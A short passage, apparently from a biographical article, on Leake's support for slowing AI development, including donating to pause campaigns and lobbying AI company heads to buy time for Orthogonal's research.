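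Leake has also supported slowing AI development. In undated comments, Leake favoured donating to groups that campaign for a pause and hoped that persuading the heads of the major AI companies might be enough to gain most of the time needed. The founding announcement had described Orthogonal's work as the research that others would be gaining time for.
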